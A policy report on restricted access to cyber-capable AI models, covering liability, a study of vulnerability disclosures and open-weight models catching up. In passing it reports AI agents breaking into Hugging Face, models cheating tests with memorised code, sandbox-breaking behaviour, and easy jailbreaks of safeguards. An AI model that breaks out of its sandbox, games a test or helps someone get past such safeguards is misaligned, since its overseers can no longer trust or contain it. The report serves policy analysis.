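Legislators could turn the Justice Department's policy into a legal defence that also covers civil suits and state charges. Researchers would then no longer depend on prosecutors' discretion. Companies would object that intruders could claim to be researchers after being caught, and that even a well-meaning test can crash a hospital's systems. The policy already requires researchers to work in a way designed to avoid harm, which partly addresses these objections. A law could also require them to promptly report what they find.

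Disclose.io describes a different kind of safe harbour, which would bar developers from treating authorised research as misuse. This is riskier because a developer can't easily check whether a user has a bank's permission, and a law that discouraged developers from refusing requests would help anyone with a convincing forged contract. Connecticut's definition is a safer start because it leaves developers free to ask for proof.

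For developers and operators, the main dispute is between strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside a model, and companies would pay for harm even where nobody yet agrees on what reasonable care is. But it could discourage useful testing, and Calo doubts that courts would adopt it without new legislation. The legal scholar Anat Lior told Axios that a negligence claim can succeed even when the AI is opaque. If a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, a court can infer fault without examining its software. She thinks frontier developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that companies should share it when their choices in hosting or deploying a model contribute to the harm.

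Negligence law could work well for AI agents if it set a few minimum duties, such as checking that a test environment is isolated, monitoring tests live and telling victims quickly. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, including who approved it and how they assessed the risk. A company might worry that these records would be used in a lawsuit to prove it knew about the danger, which is a good reason for a regulator to require them rather than leave them voluntary.

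Any form of liability can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing its own records, and California has used OpenAI's reports of lost control against the company. Lower penalties for companies that report promptly would reduce this problem, as long as victims could still recover their losses.

Compulsory insurance would help victims of a small testing firm that couldn't afford to compensate them. Insurers could also charge less to firms with better security. But many policyholders could suffer losses at once. If an insurer covers 200 participants for $5 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in a year, it would pay out an average of $10 million a year. If all 200 instead depend on one login service with a 1% chance of failing in a year, the average is the same, but the insurer would owe $1 billion in the year the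 service failed. The insurer would probably limit its cover or exclude such failures, and victims would then have to recover the rest from the participants themselves.

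## Measuring whether restricted access helped defenders

Restricted access is meant to prevent attacks, so a programme succeeds if there are fewer successful attacks than there would have been without it. Nobody can observe the attacks that didn't happen, so researchers have to estimate how many there were, usually by comparing organisations that had access with similar ones that didn't.

Most published figures count flaws rather than prevented attacks. Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would have found and used that flaw, and only for users who install the patch before the attack. Suppose participants fix 1,000 flaws, attackers would have used ten of them, and half of all users install each patch in time. The programme then protects half of the people those ten flaws would have exposed. Attackers may also learn about the other 990 flaws when they are published, and can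 then use them against anyone who hasn't updated.

### Counts of flaws found

Anthropic published its largest count in October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own search of open-source code found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 were rated high or critical. The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of them, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. If the partners with the most code were the ones who answered, the rest would add less than Anthropic expects.

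CNA does not say how many of these flaws the partners had fixed, and the total is hard to check against public records. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 CVEs published worldwide in 2026 up to early November, which is fewer than the number of flaws the surveyed partners say they verified in four months.

By late May, Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. But no flaw in Cloudflare's products became public in April or May, according to data Mosk collected. Both figures can be right, because partners keep many flaws private until they have a patch, and a flaw in code that only one company runs may never get a CVE. Cloudflare can also repair its own servers without its customers installing anything, so much of the benefit there doesn't appear in public records.

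Whether a finding counts as "verified" also depends on who checks it. VulnCheck looked at 34 published reports that Anthropic's OSS Scanner had sent to curl. The maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed the other nine. The scanner's reports are sent without review, so the partners' findings are probably better, but outsiders can't check how much better.

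Some benefits don't involve a software flaw, so a count of flaws would miss them. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account.

### How Mosk compared firms

Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London has made the most careful attempt so far to measure the effect of restricted access. For a November 2026 working paper, he collected all 176,384 CVEs published since January 2024, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. He matched each flaw to the firms whose products it affects and, where he could, recorded who found it. He dated the first known attack using catalogues kept by CISA and VulnCheck.

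The group with access consists of 13 firms: Glasswing's twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and IBM, which announced in May that it had joined. Mosk mainly compares them with 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic's ownership rules excluded all of them for the whole period. He also compares the 13 with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Some of these may have got access when Anthropic enlarged the programme on June 2, so he ends that comparison in May.

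His method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Suppose firms with access go from 20 disclosures a month to 60, while firms without it go from 5 to 10. Disclosures tripled in the first group and doubled in the second, so the method attributes a 50% increase to access. Mosk's main equation is

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

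where N is the number of a firm's flaws that become public in a month, and access is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 before. The firm effect removes lasting differences, such as size. The month effect removes anything that changes disclosures by the same proportion at every firm. What remains, β, measures the effect of access if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

Mosk tested that assumption in several ways. The two groups did not clearly diverge in the months before the partners got the model, and a test that set the launch date a year earlier showed no effect.

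### More disclosures, and no slower fixes

Between October 2025 and September 2026, disclosures at the firms with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month, compared with an earlier average of 29. The estimate is rough because there are only 13 firms. A test suited to such small groups gives a range of about 40% to 240% for the increase.

Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Disclosures of flaws such as missing permission checks rose about as much as those of memory errors, which the models are best at finding.

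The firms also don't seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports. The typical time between reserving a CVE number and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days didn't change.

Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative to test whether the extra work slowed repairs. The initiative passes outside researchers' findings to vendors and notes when each fix arrives. Relative to other vendors, firms with access fixed these flaws at least as quickly as before, and he can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still typically took one day to pass fixes on to their users.

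Both measures count only flaws that have been fixed and published, so a growing backlog wouldn't affect them. There is reason to suspect one, because the 13 firms together published about 470 more flaws a month than Mosk would have expected, whereas Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws after about a month. Anthropic calls disclosed flaws a "lagging indicator". Mosk therefore found that vendors were as quick as before to repair the flaws they did fix, but they may still have fallen behind on the flaws they found.

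### How much of the rise came from Mythos

The Chinese firms had no access to Mythos Preview or to Anthropic's public models, including Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. When Mosk allowed for a separate change at the Glasswing firms from that month, the rise linked to Mythos fell from 120% to about 63%. Much of the original estimate may therefore reflect tools that most Western firms could use without joining a restricted programme.

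Disclosures rose by about 40% relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms, which could use those tools. This comparison covers only the first two months, before most of the increase. The estimate may also be too low, because some of the 26 could have been among the about 40 unnamed organisations that got access in April. Cloudflare, which is in the comparison group, certainly was a participant, but it publishes too few flaws to change the result much.

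The best evidence that the model helped is the rise in flaws credited to Glasswing firms' own staff. The average firm published about 4 of these a month before it had access and 32 a month afterwards. But flaws credited to outsiders also rose, from about 18 a month to 54, and few of those outsiders can have had Mythos. VulnCheck, writing about AI-assisted discovery in general, thinks the wider availability of capable models is the most likely reason for the increase in reports on open-source software.

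The growth in disclosures also extends well beyond Mosk's 13 firms. Epoch AI (2026) counts high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large organisations, including Oracle, Adobe, Samsung and Mozilla. These organisations published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly high of about 490 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI has no comparison group, so its count shows the size of the increase but not the cause. Part of the increase may come from greater interest in looking for bugs. Epoch AI's *Data on Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2026) also notes that OpenAI started a similar programme on May 7.

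A single company can change such totals a lot. In Mosk's data, which include flaws of every severity, Oracle's monthly count rose from about 28 before the launch to about 719 between June and September. Anthropic reported in May that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster, but didn't say which model Oracle was using. Oracle has traditionally published its fixes in quarterly batches, which can make one month look exceptional.

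Access to Mythos very probably helped the 13 firms find more flaws. A doubling is a fair estimate of their gain relative to firms with no American models, but it is too high for what Mythos added beyond the public models.

### Where outside researchers went

Outside researchers who look for flaws in large vendors' products didn't get Mythos Preview, but now had to compete with vendors that did. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. He measured the share of each researcher's 2024 work that was on the Glasswing firms' code, then compared their output before and after the launch.

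Researchers who had worked only on those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than they would have if they had followed the trend among researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month, so they seem to have switched to other firms' code rather than stopped reporting.

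This would spread some of the benefit to firms that never had the model. But the decline is small, at about one fewer flaw every two years per researcher among the 981 who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' code. The margin of error on the 57% runs from about 7% to 80%, and Mosk warns that part of the decline may be a continuation of a drift that began in 2025.

These researchers reported less while outsiders' reports to the same firms tripled, and newcomers explain most of the difference. The number of flaws found only by people who had no credits in 2024 quadrupled. Mosk doesn't show what tools the newcomers used, but if public models brought them in, competition from other outsiders may have pushed the established researchers away as much as the vendors' own searches did.

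### Whether attackers lost anything

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. A successful defensive programme should lower this share, but the share can also fall without any attacks being prevented if the firms publish more flaws.

Attacks on Chinese products take much longer to come to light, typically 175 days after publication, so the large non-Chinese firms make a better comparison here. Relative to them, the share of flaws exploited within three months fell by about 1.2 points from 1.9%. The number of exploited flaws, however, didn't change detectably. It stayed at about 6.5 a month while disclosures rose. Adding up Mosk's firm-by-firm figures gives this:

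| Glasswing firms, per month | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | 343 | 675 |
| Exploited within three months | About 6.5 | About 6.5 |
| Share exploited | 1.9% | 1.0% |

The larger total alone lowers the share by 0.9 points, which is most of the decline Mosk estimates and well within the estimate's margin of error. Mosk also attributes the decline to dilution, and calls the evidence for this "suggestive rather than established".

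He also looked separately at zero-days, in the narrower sense of flaws already under attack when they became public. Their share fell by 60% to 70%, depending on the comparison group. This shows that the overall decline came from the firms publishing many more flaws that nobody was known to be exploiting, rather than from attackers losing interest in newly published flaws or users installing patches faster.

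Dilution would also lower the zero-day share. Vendors often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack, but a flaw that a model finds by reading code usually isn't linked to one. Adding hundreds of such flaws lowers the share even if the number of zero-days stays the same. If participants were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should eventually fall, but so far it hasn't.

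Six months may be too short to show whether restricted access helped defenders. By the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the exploits they used between April and September. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so the count varies a lot by chance. Comparing the six months before the launch with the six months after would barely distinguish a halving of that rate from chance, and detecting a drop of a quarter would take more than two years of data on each side.

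The possible harm is also uncertain. Mosk says his counts rule out a doubling of attacks, which is true for all flaws exploited within three months, taken together. But the flaws that would show whether disclosure helped attackers are those first exploited after publication, and for these his margin of error runs from a fall of nearly 80% to almost a threefold increase. Only five of the Glasswing firms' flaws from the launch period were in this group.

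Attackers do have more exploit code to use, because the number of these firms' flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds. A widely used scoring system also rated the new flaws just as likely to be exploited as the old ones. Attacks could still follow if many users don't install the patches.

VulnCheck's figures cover a different group, the 442 CVEs that it traces to Anthropic. By November 9, attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45%. Garrity, who keeps the count, takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the rate would also be low if Anthropic found dangerous flaws early and users installed the patches. The sample is too small to show that these flaws are exploited less often than usual, because the true rate could be as high as 1.6%, which is higher than the roughly 1% of all CVEs in Mosk's data that were exploited within three months.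 Many of the 442 are also recent, so attackers have had less time to exploit them.

### What the study can't measure

Anthropic chose the firms with access because their software is so important, and they are far larger than most of the Chinese firms. They might have expanded their searches for flaws in 2026 even without access. Five firms account for about two thirds of the Chinese firms' flaws, and the top two, Tenda and TOTOLINK, make low-cost routers and aren't very comparable to Microsoft.

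Chinese firms also disclose flaws under state rules. If officials had started withholding more flaws in April, the American firms would have appeared to pull ahead. Mosk found no sign of this. Public disclosures of flaws in Chinese firms' products rose from 157 to 193 a month, and the share published by bodies independent of the vendors hardly changed. This check would miss flaws that never reached a public database.

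He counts disclosed flaws, not the ones that remain in the software. A firm that publishes three times as many may be much closer to secure code, or may have found only a small share of its flaws. He also has no data on whether users installed the patches. Aspen Digital cites a rise from 32 to 43 days in the median time to fully resolve a flaw that attackers are known to be using, but doesn't say whether the large number of new patches caused it.

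Even a perfect version of the study would only compare firms that had the model with firms that didn't. It couldn't show whether restricting the model helped, because general release would have given it to more defenders and to attackers at the same time. Mosk's data come from months when attackers had no tool as good for the hardest exploits, so they can't show how either side would have fared with equal tools.

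### What a programme should publish

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic withholds the details behind its totals and asks people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to hide details of flaws that users haven't patched. That reason doesn't extend to totals, and an independent reviewer could check the confidential records behind them. These measures would be the most useful:

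| Measure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Of the flaws confirmed each month, how many remain unfixed after 30, 90 and 180 days | Whether repairs keep up, including the slow ones that averages of finished repairs leave out |
| Share of users running the fixed version after 7, 30 and 90 days | How many people the patches actually protect |
| Number of flaws that attackers used before publication, and number they first used afterwards | Whether participants are getting ahead of attackers, and whether disclosure is helping attackers |
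| Attempted attacks on machines that already have the patch | Attacks that the repair stopped |
| How many of a sample of the findings a public model also makes, at the same cost | Whether participants needed the restricted model |
| The same figures for similar organisations that joined later | How much of the change came from access |

Makers of browsers and phones can often count how many devices run each version, so they could report the second measure now. A company whose software runs on isolated hospital networks would have to survey its customers.

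The last measure would be much stronger if the order of admission were random. When a developer has more qualified applicants than it can admit at once, it could draw lots for the order within each sector. If some hospitals got the model three months before others by luck alone, any later difference in attacks between the two groups would be hard to explain another way. The developer would still have to admit the most urgent cases directly and leave them out of the comparison. Because attacks on any one organisation are rare, the draw would need hundreds of participants, so it would suit the tiers that Anthropic opened in October better than the original dozen partners.

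## When to widen or end restricted access

A developer can decide which defenders get a capability first only until someone else releases a model with the same capability. After that, attackers can use the other model, and restricting the first one mainly holds back defenders outside the programme. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had admitted about 200 organisations, at most 0.1% of that number.

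Restrictions can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face staff investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on commercial models blocked their requests, according to Aspen Digital. They had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. Aspen Digital expects restrictions to reduce risk less as open-weight models catch up. It wants the US government to help defenders get models, search software and training instead.

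### How long the head start lasts

In its June post, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have models at Mythos's level within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027). It warned that these companies might release them without safeguards. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, thought open-source models might be only five to seven months behind.

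In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI gave two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 70 short tasks in skills such as exploiting flaws and breaking encryption, then compared their release dates with those of closed models that had similar scores. On these tasks GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. V4-Pro did worse on the network than a model seven months older that wasn't among the best even then, so the range describes the strongest open-weight model better than the rest.

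AISI had compared these open-weight models with closed ones released before Mythos Preview. It said the result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Kimi K3, released in July, didn't repeat that jump. CAISI scored the model at 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The leading US models averaged 76.2% by then, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

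### Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview

The strongest candidate is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai gave selected launch partners access first, much as Anthropic had. The public release therefore came around August 28, less than five months after Project Glasswing began.

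*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (September 29, 2026), says that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

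Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants more regulation, so it has reasons to stress the danger. But the US government's estimate is similar. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the government put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Four months before GLM-5.3 came out, the leading systems were Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

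ExploitBench uses known flaws, so it can't show whether GLM-5.3 finds flaws unaided. In one session, Anthropic's researchers and GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to do much the same to Firefox. Neither exercise shows how Mythos Preview would have done on the same code with the same human help.

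A model can also do well on discovery tests by remembering code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3 in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what the tester changed, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Irregular has also seen closed models use remembered code in this way.

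The main comparisons, two of them from the tests of cheaper models described below, measured quite different tasks:

| Test | What the model had to do | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (Kumari) | Build a complete exploit from a known flaw and its patch | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| CyberGym, run by Z.ai (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*) | Trigger a known flaw, usually from a description of it | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
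| CyScenarioBench (The Straits Times) | Carry out a multi-stage attack | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |
| Vals (Mediafax) | Break into simulated company networks | DeepSeek: 73% of goals | GPT-6 Sol with Daybreak access: 81% |
| A Security (Infosecurity Magazine) | Follow supplied leads to planted flaws | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 93% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 86% |

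By early December, an open-weight model had roughly matched Mythos Preview at turning known flaws in well-protected software into exploits. None of these tests shows that the open-weight model is as good as Mythos Preview at finding unknown flaws on its own.

Anthropic's restricted models have also improved since April. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found. The head start on Mythos Preview's exploit-writing may be over while a new one has begun on Mythos 5.2.

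### Cheaper models with good search software

An attacker may not need a model as good as Mythos Preview. A harness, the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work, can make up for some of the difference. Aspen Digital cites the security researcher Niels Provos, who used a harness with Anthropic's public Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to replicate findings from Mythos. Aisle claims to have matched or beaten Mythos on some open-source code using widely available models. Aisle sells such a system, so someone independent should check the claim.

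Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* in July that even GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding flaws. That claim rests on targeted detection tasks, in which the tester has already narrowed the search. Someone replicating a published finding has a similar advantage because they know which program contains a flaw and can stop when they find it. An attacker searching a million lines of code for an unknown flaw, however, has to decide where to look and which of the model's guesses to believe.

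Jake Williams, who advises security teams for the research firm IANS, found little difference between models when he gave them source code. He writes in IANS's *Vulnerability-Finding AI Races Toward Commodity Status* (2026) that these models don't yet matter much against software whose code the attacker doesn't have. On his evidence, early access gives defenders the shortest head start for open-source software, whose maintainers are also the most overloaded.

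In November, the Israeli firm A Security put seven models into the same four-agent system and gave each 100 leads to investigate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the most flaws and cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. A Security built the test software itself, so it couldn't have been in any model's training data. But the test didn't include Mythos. The models were also given leads, so part of the search was already done, and the cost figures exclude that work.

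Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying Wired, describes a harder test by the evaluation company Vals, in which models had to break into one company's network and use it to reach another's. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol achieved 27 of 31 goals, and DeepSeek achieved 21. Across the tests, a DeepSeek attempt cost $2 to $3 and an OpenAI attempt cost $17 to $46. An attacker could therefore try DeepSeek at least five times for the price of one OpenAI attempt, and may need only one success. The lower price is also available to small companies that want to test their own networks.

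### Four to seven months against 135 days

Suppose a participant reported a flaw on April 7, the day Glasswing began. The software's maker took the usual 90 days to release a patch, and users took another 45 days to install it. If open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, the dates are these:

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 0 | The participant reports the flaw |
| July 6 | 90 | The maker releases a patch |
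| August 7 | 122 | An open-weight equivalent arrives, if the lag is 4 months |
| August 20 | 135 | Users finish installing the patch |
| About August 28 | 143 | Z.ai actually releases GLM-5.3's parameters |
| November 7 | 214 | An open-weight equivalent arrives, if the lag is 7 months |

With a 4-month lag, attackers get an equivalent model 13 days before users are safe, while a 7-month lag gives defenders 79 days to spare. If GLM-5.3 counts as equivalent, defenders had about eight days to spare.

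All of this applies only to a flaw reported on the first day. For a flaw reported r days after the launch, with a lag of L days, the time to spare is L − r − 135 days. The organisations that joined Glasswing on June 2 started 56 days late, so a flaw they reported that day would have stayed open on some machines until October 15. That is seven weeks after GLM-5.3's release and 23 days before the end of the 7-month lag. An organisation that applied when Anthropic opened its tiers on October 6 could not have finished before either date.

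Some flaws take much less time. Many of the first partners had the model for several weeks before the launch, and a maker that releases a patch in two weeks shortens the total by 76 days. Other flaws take longer because nobody has checked or reported them yet. Anthropic will use a 30-day deadline for serious flaws from January, which would cut the total from 135 days to 75 if makers can meet it.

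### How Anthropic and OpenAI widened access

Both companies widened access several times in 2026, while keeping their strongest cyber functions restricted:

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations | GPT-5.4-Cyber for its highest tiers of verified users |
| June | About 150 more organisations; Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected participants | A more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber |
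| August | Mythos 5 inside Claude Security and, later, partners' products | Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red |
| September | | GPT-6 Astra for the public with safeguards; its strongest cyber functions for a small group |
| October | Three tiers that take applications | |
| November | Mythos 5.2 and a less restrictive Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Cyber for some Red participants |

On June 2, Anthropic still lacked the safeguards it wanted for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5. This was only a partial reversal, because Fable 5, unlike Mythos 5, passed risky security requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be affected. The US government's order then made both models unavailable for part of June.

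The August expansion let defenders benefit from Mythos 5 without using it directly. According to ThaiCERT, hospitals, banks and utilities would get it through the detection and response tools they buy from Anthropic's partners. This reaches organisations with no security researchers, and a criminal with a stolen login can do much less than with direct access to the model. By November, Enterprise customers could also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the verification programme.

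Anthropic has also loosened the restrictions on its public model. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation.

A developer can widen access to older capabilities while restricting its newest ones. OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive and more capable in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety rules, and limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Everyone else got a version that refuses advanced requests.

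### What should trigger wider access

Neither company has said in advance exactly what would make it lift its restrictions. They could commit to one of four triggers:

| Trigger | Who could check it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Anyone | The developer chooses a late date, or saves its best abilities for a new model with a new date |
| Safeguards that pass a test | An outside tester such as AISI or CAISI | The developer chooses easy attacks, or blocks so much that every attack fails |
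| A set share of critical flaws patched | An auditor with access to the confidential records | The developer lowers severity ratings, withdraws old reports or stops searching |
| A rival's release | Anyone can see the release; outside testers have to confirm that the models are equal | The developer picks a test that makes the rival look strong or weak |

A fixed date for widening access gives software makers time to plan and a reason to hurry, but it depends on a forecast. If Anthropic had set a date six months after its June post, the earliest its forecast allowed, excluded defenders would have waited until December, more than three months after GLM-5.3 came out.

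Tested safeguards are the right condition for releasing a public version like Fable, whose safety depends on them, but they don't help decide when to release a version without safeguards. Safeguards that pass testing may also still be bypassed later. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's within days of its release.

Waiting for patches best fits the purpose of restricted access, but it is the least workable rule. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. At the recent pace of 23 patches a week, they would need almost three more years to patch 80% of them, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. Better models also keep finding more flaws. Mozilla says that, in its searches of Firefox, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 found. An auditor could keep the list from growing by tracking only flaws confirmed before a set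 date, and could count installed patches where the software's maker has the data.

The best trigger for widening or ending restricted access is a rival's release, provided that attackers can use the rival's model freely. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete AISI's simulated attack, within weeks of Mythos Preview. But OpenAI could still filter requests and close accounts. Z.ai can't do either once someone has downloaded GLM-5.3. Simple techniques got past that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, and a version altered to remove its refusals turned down only 6% of harmful requests. Running the full model takes a lot of computing power, so some criminals won't be able to use it, but most governments will.

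The damage from such a release may also be smaller than people feared. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight in April, because GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month with little visible harm. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software such as PHP and GitLab, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it. The wave doesn't establish whether he was right, because the disclosures show that people are finding more flaws but don't show that attackers used GLM-5.3 to exploit them.

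A developer should therefore commit to giving all verified defenders access to each level of capability once an outside tester confirms that an unprotected model has reached it. The tester should use several tasks chosen in advance, including finding flaws without leads. Since testers can be slow, the developer should also set a date by which it will widen access unless it publishes a reason not to. Four months after a model's launch, the short end of AISI's estimate, would be sensible. For Mythos 5.2, that is early March 2027, but the patch for a serious flaw that Anthropic reports on January 1 under its new deadline could take until March 17 to be released and installed.
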